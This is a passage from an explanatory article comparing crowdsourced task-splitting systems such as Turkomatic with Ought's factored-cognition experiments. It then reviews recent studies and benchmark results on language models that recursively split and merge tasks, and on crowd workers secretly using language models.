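| Context shown | The whole task tree | One workspace, plus any pointers the participant opens | One step, with up to about 600 characters of evidence |
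| Who checks | Other workers vote, and a requester may step in | No vote among several answers | At least four judges per step |
| Participants | Anonymous strangers | People from AI research organisations | Recruited judges, with Ought staff as experts |
| Preparation | Instructions in the HIT | Weekly practice and shared strategies | Instructions that Ought refined along the way |
| Reason to take part | Usually 20 cents a HIT | Interest in the research | Mainly paid contract work |
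| Purpose | Produce what the requester wants | Learn how to test factored cognition | Test whether judges with little context can recognise false claims |

The participants differed greatly in how much they knew about the work's purpose. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, wrote that its early participants understood the research background, including what amplification was and what problem it was meant to solve. He planned to replace these volunteers with contractors and run longer experiments.

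Cost also matters less for Ought's purposes than for a Turkomatic requester's. The requester pays for every subtask, so a tree with 55 of them may cost more than the result is worth. Ought could accept a division of labour that would be far too expensive with people, because in Christiano's proposal an AI eventually learns to imitate the whole tree's result without anyone running the tree. But an AI trained on a tree's wrong answers would learn those too, so accuracy matters at least as much to Ought as to someone requesting an essay.

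### Is Turkomatic the closest crowd system?

Turkomatic is the closest to HCH in structure of the crowd systems that researchers tested, because it accepted any request and let workers decide at every level whether to split the task. Soylent and CrowdForge had fixed stages, and Mobi's workers all edited one plan.

The resemblance is weaker for individual workers, because one person in HCH does the work that PDS divides among several. TurkSort was closer in this respect, since it required workers to carry out the step they chose, but it only sorted lists.

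People in HCH can also recover from an unclear question more easily. Someone who receives "List the chairs" can return "Do you mean furniture or professors?" as an answer, and the person who asked can then send a clearer question. In PDS, that reply would also count as an answer to the subtask. It would go to a vote and, if it won, on to the merge, where a worker who understood the problem couldn't send back a clearer question.

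Context is central to factored cognition because Ought wanted to know what people can do together when each of them knows very little about the job. Turkomatic showed every worker the whole tree, so it didn't test this. The extra context does make its failures more discouraging in one way, though. A subtask should be easier to write when the next worker can see what it belongs to, yet many workers wrote subtasks that nobody else could use. CrowdForge's fact-finders are a better example of people working with little context, but the researchers had written their instructions.

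The two lines of research seem to have had little contact. Ought's 2018 and 2019 updates and its report on the film experiment do not discuss Turkomatic. Alignment researchers have imagined HCH staffed by Mechanical Turk workers, but without drawing on what happened when Kulkarni and colleagues tried something similar. Some of them doubt that well-meaning workers would be enough to keep such a tree safe. They prefer a version in which, unlike in Turkomatic, a research team writes a manual on how to divide questions, tests it, and trains people to follow it.

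### What the failures are evidence of

Turkomatic's failures could be evidence against factored cognition itself. On this reading, people are bad at writing self-contained subtasks, mistakes grow as work passes between strangers, and smarter or better-paid people would have the same problems. The failures could instead come from the conditions on Mechanical Turk, where anonymous, untrained workers earned 20 cents for splitting a task, whether or not the resulting subtasks were usable.

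If both readings predict failure, then seeing a failure is only weak evidence for one over the other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that skilled people can make factored cognition work, and that a system like Turkomatic would fail 90% of the time if they can and 98% of the time if they can't. Seeing it fail should lower that 50% estimate only to about 48%.

The graduate students in Kulkarni and colleagues' study succeeded, which offers some support for the second reading, but they were a small group doing only three ordinary jobs.

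Ought's experiments make it harder to attribute all of the crowd experiments' problems to pay and skill. Its participants wanted the method to work and had time to practise, yet they also produced a tree that would not finish, misread short pieces of text, and spent far longer on a question than one person would have. However, they had less context than Turkomatic's workers and sometimes very little time to work, and in the music game one expert was trying to mislead them. Their difficulties therefore show that better workers would not have solved all of Turkomatic's problems, but not that it would have failed with better workers.

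Critics of factored cognition also point to ordinary companies, many of which struggle to divide work well despite strong financial reasons to do so. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software, which someone told only about the laser would never think of. Engineers on a team therefore keep explaining their parts to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. The day trip presents the same difficulty, since the best way to fix lunch may be to change the boat tour.

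Defenders reply that human institutions are a poor guide to HCH. Copies of one person share the same aims, so they have less reason for office politics than employees, who have their own interests. Researchers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a company must pay to train each employee. A tree of copies could also be far larger than any company, which might allow methods that no company can try.

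The critics answer that coordination is already hard in companies of about 20 people who mostly want the same thing, and usually gets worse as organisations grow. They also argue that a very large tree would favour persuasive answers over correct ones. Each person passes some answers up and drops others, so a convincing mistake could pass up through many levels even if everyone is honest. Something like this happened on a small scale in Turkomatic, where voters favoured detailed splits although they had nothing to gain from a bad one.

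Defenders are right that shared aims would remove some problems. A copy would probably read "List the chairs" as the writer intended, because both would have the same habits of speech. But copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. Asking three of them to each split a task and a fourth to choose the best version would catch occasional carelessness, but not something the original person tends to overlook.

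## Language models in the workers' place

A program can send thousands of requests to the same language model, whereas copies of one person exist only in thought experiments. The model has only the text in each request, or call, to work from, much like a worker who opens a HIT without having seen the rest of the job.

### A student's version of price-divide-solve

In 2023, students on a course at Carnegie Mellon University rebuilt crowdsourcing workflows with a language model in place of the workers. *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2023) reports on 20 of these attempts. Each student chose one of seven workflows, wrote prompts for its steps, and compared the results with those of a single prompt for the whole job. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which is much less capable than the models of 2026.

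One student chose price-divide-solve, one of the seven, and used it to write short essays. Classmates rated the result a correct reproduction, and the student judged that it beat the single prompt on most of the test inputs. This is very little evidence, because the student built the system, chose the tests and scored them, and the course required only three tests. A method no better than a single prompt would win most of three tests half the time.

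If subtasks returned conflicting facts, the model kept both when merging the results, so the final text described a university's mascot as a Scot and also as an owl. Wu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in other workflows. People who merge text tend to drop whatever is weak or out of place, partly to reduce their own work, but the model kept adding material.

Two of the three students who rebuilt Soylent's workflow left out its voting step. One reasoned that language models do not vary in effort and accuracy the way people do. Wu and colleagues disagree, arguing that a vote can still catch a bad answer because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

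### Subproblems for workers who cannot see the original

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, describe a method, RDD, that is close to PDS:

```
RDD(problem):
    ask the model to call this a unit problem or list subproblems
    if it is a unit problem:
        ask the model to solve it
    otherwise:
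        run RDD on each subproblem, once any answers it needs are ready
        ask the model to merge the answers and fix mistakes it finds
```

The prompt for a split begins "You manage {width} workers", where {width} is a number, and forbids using more workers than that. It states that the workers will see neither the original problem nor each other's subproblems, so every description must contain all the data and instructions a worker needs. Turkomatic's best workers wrote self-contained descriptions without being told to. Turkomatic also showed everyone the whole tree, whereas RDD leaves it out of the prompts so that they don't get longer at each level.

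The model can make one subproblem depend on another by giving each a label. In this invented example, the software waits for the first answer and pastes it into the second question:

```
[P-1] Who wrote Middlemarch?
[P-2] In which town was {P-1} born?
```

A serial mark in PDS only puts subtasks in order. The labels also record which answer each subproblem needs and where it belongs.

The limit on width does not limit the whole tree, which can still grow forever if the model splits problems too often. The prompt even allows a split into a single subproblem, which could be the original problem reworded. RDD therefore allows stopping rules besides the model's own judgment.

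Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested RDD in 2025 with Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. In one task, the model had to pick out the letter at a given position in each name on a list and write the letters in order. In the other, whose steps depend on each other, it had to replace each word on a list with its length, then reverse the list. They used 100 problems for each list length.

The main comparison was with a direct method, which asks the model to reason through the whole problem several times and then pick the most consistent answer. This method did better on short lists. When the prompts contained only examples of other kinds of problem, RDD overtook it when lists reached between 10 and 20 names on the letter task, and between five and seven words on the other task. The table shows how often each step of RDD succeeded on the letter task.

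| Names in the list | Splits correct | Unit problems correct | Merges correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

At 90 names, RDD led with 11% of its answers right. This rose to 45% when the prompts included examples of the letter task itself.

Splitting was the most reliable step here, while in Turkomatic it was a major source of failure. But a list of names is about as easy as any task to split, because it can be cut anywhere. Merging went wrong more often on long lists, even though it only required joining letters in the right order.

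The final answers are worse than any single step because errors multiply. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues estimate the chance of a correct answer by multiplying the chances that the split, the merge and every subproblem are right. At the rates for 50 names, one split into four unit problems would succeed with probability

1.00 × 0.93 × 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.67

Splitting is then worthwhile only if the model would solve the original task directly less than 67% of the time. More generally, splitting and merging must together be more reliable than solving the task directly, and each subtask must be easier than its parent. A subtask that merely restates its parent fails the second condition.

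The formula doesn't account for repairs during the merge. In some runs the model mislabelled a dependency, so a subproblem was to reverse a list but didn't include the list. The merge prompt included the parent problem, and the model sometimes detected the omission and reached the correct answer by solving the parent directly, without any benefit from the split.

For 100 lists of 90 names, RDD took 5.8 hours and produced about 290,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes), while repeated direct attempts took 21.3 hours and produced 1.13 million tokens. However, the direct method made about 22 calls per problem, including its votes, and averaged around 510 tokens per call. A single direct attempt would probably have used far fewer tokens than RDD, which needed about 2,900 per problem.

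### Two and three levels of splitting

Newer systems let a model split its work by writing code. In *Recursive Language Models*, Alex Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long input in a Python session instead of giving it to the model. (Haoqi Zhang, who worked on Mobi, is a different researcher.) The model starts with little more than the input's length and first few words. It then writes code to search the text, split it and call a model on the pieces, though it can also make no calls.

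The researchers set a maximum depth. At depth 0, the model can write code but cannot call another model. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, which cannot split their work further. At depths 2 and 3, the models it calls can open their own sessions and split the work again. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and a later version added the deeper runs. The researchers used GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, both from 2025, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering GPT-5's calls.

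| Task | Model | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare pairs of entries | GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Label and count entries | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Answer questions about code | GPT-5 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
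| | Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Research in 1,000 documents | GPT-5 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

All scores are out of 100. Much of the improvement came from searching the input with code at depth 0, before any splitting. The 1,000 documents, for instance, were too long for either model to read at once.

Deeper splitting helped GPT-5 most when it had to compare pairs of entries, though that test had only 20 questions. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the input, so there is a lot of work to divide. The cost rose only slightly, from 33 cents a question at depth 1 to 39 cents at depth 3. With more depth, Qwen3-Coder scored higher on the research task but lower on the other three. On questions about code, its score fell by 12 points between depths 1 and 3, while its cost rose from 92 cents to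 $1.65. Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors in the code it wrote, which it repeated at every level.

They also found that the first split affected the final score, even though models often recovered from a bad one. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 attempted chains of problems whose parts depended on each other, with splitting limited to one level. It scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could split, and 65.6% when the prompt also gave hints about how to split. On the mathematics problems, it scored 26% alone, 5.6% when it could split, and 32% with hints, so splitting without hints sharply lowered the score. The hints served much the same purpose as a first split that a requester writes for a crowd.

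Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the original tests in March 2026 with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found no benefit from a second level. Without splitting the task, both models found a phrase hidden in a long text every time. DeepSeek's score fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, while Kimi's fell to 90% at both depths. DeepSeek's average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds without splitting to 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In labelling and counting entries, Kimi scored 86.6 without splitting, 60 at depth 1 and 55 at depth 2.

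DeepSeek's score on that task rose from 0 to 42.1 with splitting, then fell to 33.7 at depth 2. But Wang found that in one run that scored zero, the model had worked out the answers but written them as long explanations instead of in the required format. The jump may therefore have little to do with reasoning.

Each of these scores comes from one run of 20 questions. DeepSeek's fall from 20 correct answers to 14 on the hidden phrase would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, but the difference between 17 at depth 1 and 14 at depth 2 could easily be chance. The evidence that splitting hurts when a model can already do the whole task is therefore stronger than the evidence that two levels of splitting are worse than one. The formula for RDD also predicts that splitting hurts in this case. As models improve at solving whole problems, splits and merges have to become more reliable to be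 worth using.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) makes a theoretical case for depth. It compares models that can each read only a limited amount of text at once. Recursion with a fixed number of levels gives them no more power than summarising their notes as they go, but unlimited depth lets them solve problems that take exponentially many steps. These proofs assume that a model makes every step correctly, and exponentially many calls would require far too much computation in practice.

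Most models in these tests had no special training in splitting work. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks, and its scores with their method rose by a median of 28%. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) aims to train a model on the whole procedure, including when to delegate, how to word a subtask and how to combine the results.

Such training needs a way to score the splits themselves, because even a pointless subtask can be solved perfectly. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (October 2026) has the same model write the subtasks, solve them and judge whether the delegated work succeeded. Rewarding the model based on these judgments added little when subtasks were shallow and nearly independent. It helped when tasks were hardest to split well because their subtasks depended on each other, as they do in Mobi's day trips.

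### What changes with one tireless solver

*Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that researchers who use language models as workers often overlook decades of crowdsourcing research, but it adds that these models differ fundamentally from human workers. Turkomatic's failures are a good test of both points.

Starvation disappears because a model takes every task as soon as the software sends it, even if the task is dull, vague or badly paid. The 13 steps that the truth-or-lies essay needed in sequence would take minutes instead of hours or days. It also no longer matters who picks up the first HIT. In the RDD tests, 100 lists of 20 names took exactly 1,000 calls and 100 lists of 50 names took exactly 1,700, which suggests that lists of the same length nearly always produced trees of the same size.

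But workers who ignored a bad subtask also kept the task tree from growing out of control, and a model does not provide this check. Limiting depth helps, but a program can still make any number of calls at one level. For example, code that calls a model on every pair among 1,000 entries makes 499,500 calls. Zhang and colleagues list exploding costs as an unsolved problem. Their typical run cost less than asking the model directly, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average cost above that of asking directly. In one of Wang's runs, DeepSeek spent over 12 minutes on a single question, writing out its steps and checking answers it already had.

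Context is also still lost, because one call does not have the information in another, even when both use the same model. Wang asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text, where made-up numbers had been hidden for the test. At depth 2, DeepSeek ignored the text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with those numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable. Turkomatic's workers made the same kind of mistake when they looked for department chairs at IKEA.

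The parent may have no way to detect such a mistake. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a design in which a call returns only its answer to the parent, without the working. This keeps the parent's text short but also hides any wrong assumption behind the answer.

Restating a task is harmless in some of these systems. When RDD splits a list of names, it prompts the model to repeat the original instruction word for word for each part. The splitting still ends because each part has fewer names. Restating an instruction like "Write about truth and lies" doesn't make the task smaller, because there is no list to shorten.

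Bad merges also remain, such as the two mascots in 2023 and RDD's errors in joining letters. Using a single solver removes problems of pay, waiting and uneven effort, but it helps much less with problems that arise because one step has to rely on a short text from another.

### Crowd workers who use language models

If someone repeated the 2012 experiment today, some of the workers would probably use language models to do their tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a test in which Mechanical Turk workers summarised abstracts of medical papers. The researchers trained software to recognise text written by a language model and estimated that workers had used a model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

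A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at around 30% when workers had no instructions about using models. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the figure by about half. The summaries people made with models were good but resembled each other. However, workers who were asked not to use models included fewer of the key terms in their summaries.

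For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The true share of affected studies is probably higher, because nobody can yet detect such use reliably. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had noticed it. The most common signs were a typical AI writing style and suspiciously fast work. Nine of the 155 reported using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

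Even a modest rate of model use would affect most task trees. If workers had an independent 30% chance of using a model for each of the nine splits, passages and merges in the truth-or-lies essay, only about 4% of such essays would be entirely human work. Halving that chance would raise the share to 23%. These rates come from summary-writing tasks, and workers might use models more or less often for splits.

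Voting would also become less useful. Three workers who paste the same subtask into the same chatbot may submit similar splits with the same fault. Velutharambath and colleagues found that, among researchers who had noticed model use, about a third had spotted it because answers were too alike. A chatbot can also write a long, tidy list in seconds, so voters who favour detail would have even less reason to take length as a sign of care.

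A repeat would also need another platform, because Mechanical Turk has closed. If more jobs succeeded than in 2012, the researchers could not tell whether people had become better at splitting work, the new workers were more careful, or a model had written the splits. To study people, they would have to watch participants work without access to a model. They could then run the same requests with a model openly filling every role, at the same redundancy, and compare the resulting task trees.
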